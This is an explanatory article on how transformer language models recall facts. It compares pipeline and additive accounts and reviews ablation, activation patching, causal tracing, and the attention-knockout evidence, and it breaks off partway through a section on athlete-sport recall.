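# How Transformer Language Models Recall Facts: A Chain of Necessary Steps or a Sum of Independent Contributions

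## Factual recall and the two accounts of how it works

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to complete a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. For example, a model given the text "The Colosseum is in the country of" continues with "Italy". The fact must come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks, have proposed two accounts of how the parameters produce the right word. In the pipeline account, recall is a sequence of steps, each of which needs the output of the previous one. In the additive account, the model sums several separate signals, each of which makes "Italy" more likely by itself. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters, and it may not apply to larger ones.

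A fact of this kind has three parts. The subject is the thing asked about (the Colosseum), the relation is the property being asked for (its country), and the attribute is the answer (Italy). *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), the source of the Colosseum prompt, also uses the set of attributes that belong to the subject, such as Italy and Rome, and the set that could answer the relation, such as Italy and Spain. The correct attribute is in both sets. Most research on recall uses the three-part scheme, although it is a simplification. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer without a year.

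### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which read a text and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J has 28.

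A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it. If x(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, then

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads at that position and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes back into it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

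Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights that determine how much it reads from that position and each earlier one. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a matrix, which is fixed after training and determines what the head copies, and then takes the weighted sum of the results. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the model adds their outputs together.

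The MLP, also called the feedforward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized picture of how an MLP could store a fact. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of an MLP there responds to the two names occurring together, the nonlinear function suppresses spurious responses, and the second matrix adds associated information, such as playing basketball or belonging to the Chicago Bulls. An MLP could likewise respond to "Colosseum" by adding Italy and Rome.

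After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-J). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(Italy) = exp(z(Italy)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to Italy's logit alone multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

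Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the Colosseum prompt, the positions of the subject, "The Colosseum", therefore have no access to the relation, "is in the country of", even though the computer may process all the positions at the same time. If layers load facts about the Colosseum into the residual stream at the subject positions, they cannot select the country and leave out the city. The prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "of", so information about the Colosseum has to move there from the subject positions, and only attention heads can carry it.

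The restriction depends on word order. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", in which the relation comes before the name, so the positions of the name can attend to it.

### A composition or a sum

On the pipeline account the answer is a composition of functions. Geva and colleagues propose the best-known version, in which the model enriches the subject with many attributes, passes the relation to the last token, and extracts the matching attribute there. As a formula:

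answer = extract(enrich(subject), relation)

The output of one function is the input of another. If enrichment fails, extraction may work perfectly and still return nothing useful, because the vector it reads does not encode Italy. In its strict form, the account implies that recall fails if any one step fails.

On the additive account the natural object to study is the logit of the answer, and this is a sum:

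z(Italy) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In a sum, losing one term lowers the total by the size of that term and leaves the other terms unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism "additive" only if several components each raise the correct logit directly and independently. The components must also differ in kind, so two copies of the same component do not count, and their outputs must reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if no single component ranks it first. Suppose one component responds to the Colosseum by adding 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and another responds to the word "country" by adding 2 to the logits of Italy and Spain. Neither component singles out Italy, but together they add 4 to Italy and 2 each to Rome and Spain, which puts the odds of Italy against Rome at about 7 to 1.

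Each account has some plausibility even before testing. Attention can only draw on earlier positions, so the model has to process the subject first and move the result later, which fits a pipeline. For the additive account, Chughtai and colleagues speculate that several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one deep circuit because they need fewer steps of composition. They also suggest that small amounts of support for wrong answers do little harm after the softmax, as long as the right answer scores well ahead.

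Transformers are both sequential and additive by construction, so the architecture alone does not settle which account is right. Layer 10 reads a stream to which layer 9 has already written, and the final vector is the sum of everything the layers wrote. The two accounts differ on whether later contributions in trained models depend on earlier ones, and on how many terms in the sum favour the right answer without help from the others. In the first version of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, from June 2025, Nief, Reber and colleagues write that it is not clear a priori whether the features in a model build on each other. They ask whether models enrich the subject with a newly learned fact immediately, recall the fact just before the prediction, or do both through redundant heuristics. To investigate this, they run a pretrained model with finetuned weights at chosen token positions.

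### Order and necessity

Two questions in this debate are easily confused. One is whether the steps come in order, so that a later component works on what an earlier one produced. The other is whether each step is necessary, so that the answer fails without it. In a strict pipeline, both are true, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other.

Steps can occur in order without all being necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Each step can therefore depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. Mueller expects such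 cases to be common in neural networks, where many components influence each later one. The exception is a bottleneck, a point that every path from the earlier component to the later one must pass through.

Components can also be necessary without working in sequence. Chughtai and colleagues describe a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, a separate circuit adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias of 1.5 favours "false". For the number 6, the circuits add 2 in total, which exceeds the bias, so the model correctly answers "true". Removing either circuit lowers the total to 1, so the model wrongly answers "false". The correct answer needs both circuits, although neither uses the other's output. A wrong answer after a deletion is therefore weak evidence for a pipeline, because it may only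 mean that the deleted term was larger than the model's margin.

A third arrangement is redundancy. In another example Mueller discusses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Removing Billy's throw then has no effect, and his role becomes visible only once Suzy's throw is removed.

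These arrangements differ most clearly in what happens when both of two components fail. Take components A and B that together raise Italy's logit by 4. In idealized form, with invented numbers, the table gives the part of that rise that remains:

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: B works only on A's output, and A adds nothing by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
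| Sum: A and B add 2 each | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundancy: either one alone supplies the full 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Real components may not fit neatly into any one row. For example, two signals may each have a strong effect alone but add little to each other because a later function is near its maximum. Mueller thinks multiple causes in a neural network will usually be additive rather than truly redundant, so each would have a measurable share of the effect.

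### Chains that add up

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different levels of the same computation. The algebra is short. Let x be the vector that enters a two-layer model, and let each layer add a linear function of what it reads: A for the first layer, B for the second. After the first layer the stream holds x + Ax. The second layer reads all of this, and the result is

x + Ax + B(x + Ax) = x + Ax + Bx + BAx

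Each term on the right is a complete path from input to output, and the paths add. The path BAx is a small pipeline, so removing either layer eliminates it, but removing A leaves Bx intact. Elhage and colleagues use this expansion to analyse transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. It is exact only if one holds the attention weights fixed and ignores layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer. MLPs are nonlinear, so in a full model B(x + Ax) need not equal Bx + BAx, and one has to measure whether two routes add.

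For the Colosseum, early MLPs might write Italy into the residual stream at the subject's last token, and a head might then copy it to "of". On a second route, a head might carry little more than the building's identity to "of", where late MLPs supply the country. Each route has steps in a fixed order and fails completely if any of them fails. But the logit for Italy is the sum of what both routes contribute, so removing the early MLPs would remove only the first route's contribution. Recall would therefore look like a pipeline to someone who studied a single route and like a sum to someone who looked only at the logits.

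Recent work describes structures of this general type. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) study prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and distinguish two routes. In one, the year alters the subject's vector, and in the other, information about the year passes directly to the last token. The contributions of the two routes approximately add. Hochman and colleagues define a minimal path as a set of layers that suffices for the answer but no longer does if any layer is removed. Because "minimal" here means irreducible rather than shortest, a single fact can have several such paths. A layer can therefore be necessary to its path even when the model can recall the fact through another.

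### Why the answer matters

Developers sometimes want to change one fact in a model without retraining it. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, do this by rewriting MLP weights in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. If recall were a single pipeline with one lookup step, correcting that step would correct the fact. But in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) point out that the success of such a local change is puzzling if the model has other routes to the old answer. They conclude that the edits suppress the original fact but leave it in the weights, which would explain why an edit often fails to carry over to related facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) concluded that the layer where a standard test locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. Hochman and colleagues suggest this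 is because an edit can succeed at any transformation the recall depends on, wherever the knowledge itself resides.

The same issue affects how far one can trust an explanation of a model's behaviour. An explanation usually names the components responsible, which researchers often find by disabling components one at a time. Mueller warns that this procedure systematically misses redundant causes, and that it may miss some kinds of feature more than others if models encode those kinds more redundantly. The choice of score can also hide causes. A researcher who measures only Italy's lead over Spain will miss every component that raises all country names equally, because its effect cancels in the subtraction. Chughtai and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on prompts where the model has to pick one of two people's names. They argue that the score captured how the model chose between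 the names but not how it came to predict a name at all.

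## What deleting and restoring parts of a model can show

Researchers test whether recall is a chain, a sum or a set of redundant routes by changing a model's internal vectors while it runs and measuring the effect on the answer. They either delete a component's output or replace it with the output from another prompt. The results are easy to misread because they depend on whether the test removes or restores information and on how the effect is scored.

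### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the country of" and overwrites one attention head's output before it reaches later layers. If the logit for Italy falls, the head was contributing to the answer. The simplest version, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a model. They consider mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over many texts, slightly more principled. But even an average can be a value that never occurs in practice. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no values occur.

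Ablation is also imprecise, because deleting an output could damage recall by removing any of several kinds of information. In a run on the Colosseum prompt, the vectors encode that the text is English, that it states a location, and which landmark it is about. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a vector with the one from the same place in a run on a similar prompt, so only the information that differs between the prompts changes. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre tests how the model handles the landmark, and swapping "country" for "city" tests how it handles the relation. The landmark swap will miss any component that only encodes that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

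The standard procedure takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in the country of", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in the country of", and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one vector with the saved one from the clean run.

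The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The usual score is the logit difference, d = z(Italy) − z(France), rescaled as

effect = (d(patched) − d(corrupted)) / (d(clean) − d(corrupted))

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If d is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 5/10, or one half.

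Causal tracing corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's vectors instead of swapping the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). When they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. On a task where the model has to choose between two names, the attention heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

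### Noising and denoising

The three-run procedure uses denoising, which restores one part of a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting one corrupted vector into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. A part can pass one test and fail the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so noising identifies the whole circuit. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output is not enough, because the word at the second position is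 still random. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, because the model computed it from clean inputs and it already includes the head's effect.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalize this contrast. They describe a model's circuits as combinations of three gates, in which two or more components feed a later one. Their toy versions have two inputs, A₁ and A₂, which normally each output 1 and output 0 after removal. The receiving component B applies a function to their sum x, using ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0:

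- In an AND gate, B = ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 if at least one input is present.
- In an ADDER gate, B = ReLU(x), so each input adds its own amount. With inputs of 1 and 1.5, B is 2.5 with both, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither.

The table shows what happens when a researcher changes one input at a time, and which view of recall each gate matches.

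| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Matching view of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails: finds both inputs | No change: misses both inputs | Necessary steps |
| ADDER | Output loses that input's share: finds both | Output gains that input's share: finds both | Summed contributions |
| OR | No change: misses both inputs | Output recovers: finds both | Backups |

Both inputs to an AND gate can be necessary without working in sequence, as in the divisibility example, so an AND gate alone does not establish a pipeline. Testing the order requires path patching, in which the replaced vector reaches only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether A affects the answer only through B, or affects it directly while B takes A's output as input and amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

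The choice of prompts also determines which gates an experiment can detect. In the pipeline account, extraction is an AND gate because it needs both the enriched subject and the relation. But the Colosseum and Louvre prompts share the relation, so it stays intact in the corrupted run, and restoring the subject alone can recover Italy. Denoising can reveal the gate only if the corrupted prompt changes both parts, as in "The Louvre is in the city of". In a strict pipeline, restoring only the subject would then give Rome, restoring only the relation would give France, and restoring both would give Italy. If recall is additive, each restoration should raise Italy's logit by itself.

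Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, by comparing the results of the two tests. They labelled a connection AND if only noising detected it, OR if only denoising detected it, and ADDER if both did. This works only if the two searches keep similar numbers of connections; otherwise many ADDER connections get the wrong label. As a check, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak confirmation, since they had selected these connections partly because noising did not detect them.

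On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, needed input from both heads that detect a repeated name and heads that read the previous token. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, which suggests that these inputs are interchangeable. ADDER gates tended to combine early and late layers, often through MLPs, and contributed the most to the output. The relative numbers of the three gates depended heavily on the search method, so they are weak evidence about the model itself. The results show that all three arrangements can occur in a small model, but none of the study's three tasks was factual recall, so they don't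 show which arrangement dominates when the model recalls a fact.

Gates can also be nested. Each minimal path that Hochman and colleagues describe is an AND gate of layers, and the alternative paths together form an OR gate.

### Changing two parts at once

Noising one component at a time misses OR gates because the other input can still produce the answer, just as stopping Suzy's throw alone does not save the bottle. Some search methods partly avoid this by leaving earlier deletions in place. If A₁ is corrupted first, the answer does not change, but corrupting A₂ as well then breaks it. These methods therefore list A₂ as a cause and A₁ as irrelevant, and would do the reverse if they had started with A₂. Testing every combination is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and vastly more sets of three or more.

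Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. Varied prompts also help, because neurons with different roles can look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts. For example, one neuron may respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, while both raise the logits of country names. It is unclear how often such cases arise. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had documented self-repair, in which a backup takes over after a deletion, but had not yet shown that language models contain components that are fully redundant while both are active.

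Even when single tests find both components, they may not predict what happens when both change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Let f be the score, and let A′ and B′ be replaced versions of an earlier component A and a later component B. The comparison they need is

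[f(A′, B) − f(A′, B′)] − [f(A, B) − f(A, B′)]

This is B's effect after A has changed, minus B's effect when A is intact. It is 0 for an ADDER gate. For an AND gate whose output is 0 or 1, it is −1, because B has no effect without A. For an OR gate, it is +1, because B matters only without A. Ordinary patching does not supply the two terms with A′, because when a researcher patches A, the model recomputes B from the changed input and B does not keep its original value.

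Kadu and colleagues ran the missing tests on two attention heads involved in the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small. The earlier head steers attention away from the repeated name, and the later one copies the other name to the output. With the later head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The two heads' effects on the final score were therefore close to additive, even though the heads work in sequence. The three researchers treat this result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. In a separate analysis of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, they used the connection between two components to estimate which interaction single patches were likely to miss. In 171 of the runs, that interaction was more than ten times as visible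 when they patched both components at once.

### How the measure changes the result

A sum of contributions to a logit can look like a chain if one measures the effect in probability. Suppose two sources each add 3 to the answer's logit, and 99 rival tokens all have logits of 0. If the answer's logit is z, the softmax gives it a probability of exp(z) / (exp(z) + 99). This is 1% with neither source, about 17% with one, and about 80% with both. Removing either source from the full model loses about four fifths of the gain in probability, and restoring either one alone recovers only about a fifth. This is close to the pattern of an AND gate, although the sources never interact. Each one multiplies the answer's odds by about 20, whether or not the other is present.

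Larger contributions instead make the sum look like an OR gate. If each source adds 8 rather than 3, the probability is about 97% with one source and almost 100% with both, so removing either one barely lowers it.

Top-k accuracy, which records whether the answer is among the k highest-ranked tokens, misleads in the same way. The table uses the earlier example, in which the sources add 3 each, and counts a tie as a miss.

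| Measure | Neither source | One source | Both sources | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 3 | 6 | ADDER |
| Probability | 1% | 17% | 80% | AND |
| Top-1 | No | Yes | Yes | OR |
| Top-1, with one rival raised to 4 | No | No | Yes | AND |
| Top-5, with one rival raised to 4 | No | Yes | Yes | OR |

In every row, top-k accuracy measures only whether the answer ranks in the top k, so a large contribution can leave the score unchanged and a small one can appear decisive. This matters for the grafting experiments discussed later, which Nief and colleagues score mainly by top-5 accuracy. They chose it partly because their models often rank a common word such as "the" above the right name, and they report that other values of k change the size of the effects but not the overall pattern.

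The choice of measure also affects results on factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens of the subject. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the measure changed which tokens appeared more important. They also found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. They measured this in probability, where such an excess could arise even if the layers' contributions to the logits simply add. But the excess was typically at least 20% across their other combinations of measures and methods, so some of it may reflect layers that depend on one another.

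A similar doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' gates. They measured damage by KL divergence, which captures how far the model's output probabilities have moved and is not linear in logits either. In the example with two sources that each add 3 to the answer's logit, removing one gives a divergence of about 0.97 and removing both gives about 3.2, which is more than three times as much rather than twice. Some gates that they classified as AND or OR may therefore be sums.

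Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are roughly linear in it. But a patch that only damages the model can raise this difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like an improvement. They advise checking the individual logits and computing several measures.

### What a patch overwrites

Whatever the measure, patching the vector at a token position also doesn't show which layer supplied the answer. The vector after layer 20, for example, contains what all the layers up to that point wrote there. Suppose a researcher copies this vector at "of" from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and the answer changes from France to Italy. The MLP in layer 20 may have supplied Italy from its own weights, or a head in layer 12 may have copied Italy from the subject and the later layers may have left it unchanged. The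 patch gives the same result in both cases. Patching only the MLP's output narrows the possibilities, but the MLP computed that output from a vector that may already have contained Italy.

The problem also arises when a patch removes information. Nief and colleagues consider taking a model finetuned on new facts and replacing a vector at the last token with the one from the original pretrained model. In an early layer, this may erase the information that determines what attention copies from earlier positions. In a late layer, it may erase what attention has already copied. Either way, the model can fail to recall the new fact even if the patched layer did nothing to retrieve it. Later layers also still use finetuned weights, and the vectors at other positions may still contain the new fact.

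To isolate what a component does, researchers would have to change its computation without changing its input. Weight grafting attempts this by swapping the component's weights instead of its activations.

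## Recall as a three-step pipeline

Researchers developed the pipeline account in 2022 and 2023, mainly by restoring noised vectors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and by blocking attention between tokens. These experiments gave good evidence that recall happens in stages with a fixed order, but the evidence that each stage is necessary is weaker.

### Causal tracing and the early site

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which of a model's internal vectors matter for a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". After adding noise to the subject, they restore one internal vector at a time and compare two changes in the answer's probability:

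total effect = p(clean) − p(noised)

indirect effect = p(noised, with one vector restored) − p(noised)

Across 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the right token had an average probability of about 27%. Noise cut this to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector helped most at two sites. The late site is the prompt's last token in the upper layers, which was unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The early site is the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring one vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

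Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer of either kind had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token.

The researchers also tested whether the middle MLPs process the output of the lower layers. They restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between layers. A low-layer vector therefore helps only because later MLPs process it, while a higher-layer vector already contains what those MLPs add, as expected if recall is a chain of steps.

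From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs respond to the subject by adding memorized properties, and that attention in the upper layers copies the accumulated total to the last token. Under this proposal, the stages form a chain, but the MLP stage is itself a sum of contributions from several layers. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

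Some prompts depart from the average pattern. For a prompt about who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For one about where Madame de Montesson died, it was the title "Madame". The overall pattern held in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers appeared to matter more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported the same two sites in all four models tested, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early site was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that their recall is more spread out.

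The size of the early site also depends on the method. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. Swapping subjects instead of adding noise also weakens the peak. Zhang and Nanda say that restoring several layers together may inflate the peak, because the restored layers can block the flow of corrupted information.

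Meng and colleagues' second line of evidence came from editing facts with ROME, which treats one matrix of an MLP as a table that maps a vector for the subject to a vector for its properties, and inserts a new entry. On average, edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which matches the early site. But Hase and colleagues found no such match when they compared tracing and editing fact by fact, on 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 worked almost every time. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model normally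 looks up the fact in the edited layer.

### Step 1: subject enrichment

Causal tracing identifies which vectors affect a model's prediction, but not what those vectors encode. Geva and colleagues investigated their content in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng's group had built.

To read an intermediate vector, they multiplied it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, as if the model had to make its prediction at that point. For the football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "Award". To score such lists automatically, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and removed common words, which left about 1,100 tokens per subject.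 They then computed

attributes rate = (number of the 50 top-scoring tokens that appear in the subject's Wikipedia set) / 50

At the subject's last token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The rate for the average of the subject's initial token vectors was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of this information.

Sublayer knockout showed that the subject's attributes come mainly from early MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The researchers set to zero the output of either the MLPs or the attention heads at the subject's last token over ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Cancelling early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. Other models may work differently. In similar tests, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that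 early attention was central in most Qwen models.

The attributes rate is an imperfect measure. Geva and colleagues warn that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary only approximates what it encodes, especially in early layers, so the rise could come from the projection getting more accurate. They think this cannot explain the whole trend, because the rate starts low and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The rate also counts words associated with a subject even if they aren't true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate also doesn't show that the vector contains the particular attribute a prompt asks for. The 88% drop is therefore evidence that enrichment depends on early MLPs, but it doesn't show that the model's answer depends on them.

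### Step 2: relation propagation

To find out when information reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which stops one position from reading another in chosen layers. An attention head computes its weights as

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

where QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of positions, d is the length of the vectors that the head compares, and M is a mask. Normally M is 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones, which is how the model prevents a token from reading ahead. Attention knockout also sets M to −∞ for a chosen earlier position. Because exp(−∞) is 0, that position gets no weight, and the weights on the others grow so that they still sum to 1.

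The researchers blocked the last token from attending either to the subject or to the other tokens, which they took to express the relation, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In the Colosseum prompt, "of" would therefore receive information about "country" before information about the Colosseum. Subject information arrived in the same layers even when the subject came after the relation in the sentence.

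The last token of the subject mattered more than the subject's other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, blocking every subject token except the last usually left the prediction intact, while blocking the last one typically lowered the answer's probability by 50 to 100%. This is consistent with the early site found by causal tracing.

The size of these effects is less reliable than their order. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is, and in many prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, but both peaks remained in the same order.

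Attention knockout can also miss information that moved before the blocked layers. The researchers call this leakage, and they blocked several layers at once to reduce it. But information can still move indirectly, for example from "Colosseum" to "country" in an early layer and then to "of". Chughtai and colleagues report a case of this in Pythia 6.9B, where facts about the subject reach the last token through the relation tokens. Blocking the relation tokens may therefore also remove some information about the subject.

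### Step 3: attribute extraction

The last token's vector already encodes the relation by the time that token attends to the subject. Geva and colleagues proposed that this vector works as a query and that attention returns the matching attribute. To test this, they projected each layer's attention output at the last token onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event if the top-scoring token was the model's final answer. At least one layer had such an event in 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. For MLP outputs, the figures were 31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

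In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens, although a few very poor ranks could account for much of that average. In the attention output it ranked first, so attention did more than copy the token that already ranked highest.

In the most direct test of whether extraction depends on enrichment, the researchers gave the attention heads in later layers the subject's vectors from an early layer of the same run, such as layer 1 or 5, in place of the usual ones. This reduced the extraction rate by up to half. Doing the same with the other tokens' vectors had a weaker effect, which suggests that those tokens need less preparation. The test may overstate the role of enrichment, because heads in later layers never receive early-layer vectors in normal use and may handle them badly for reasons other than the missing enrichment.

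Some heads may not need an enriched subject, because they could supply the answer from the subject's identity alone. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". This analysis also relies on projection, and it applies the head's weights to initial token vectors instead of the processed vectors the head normally reads.

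### How a name becomes a fact

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, examined the enrichment step more closely by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Athletes are a useful test because one part of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

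The team simplified the model piece by piece and checked how often it still chose the right sport out of the three. This gave a more detailed sequence:

1. Attention in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear function can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, read the sport from that vector and raise its logit at the last token of the prompt.

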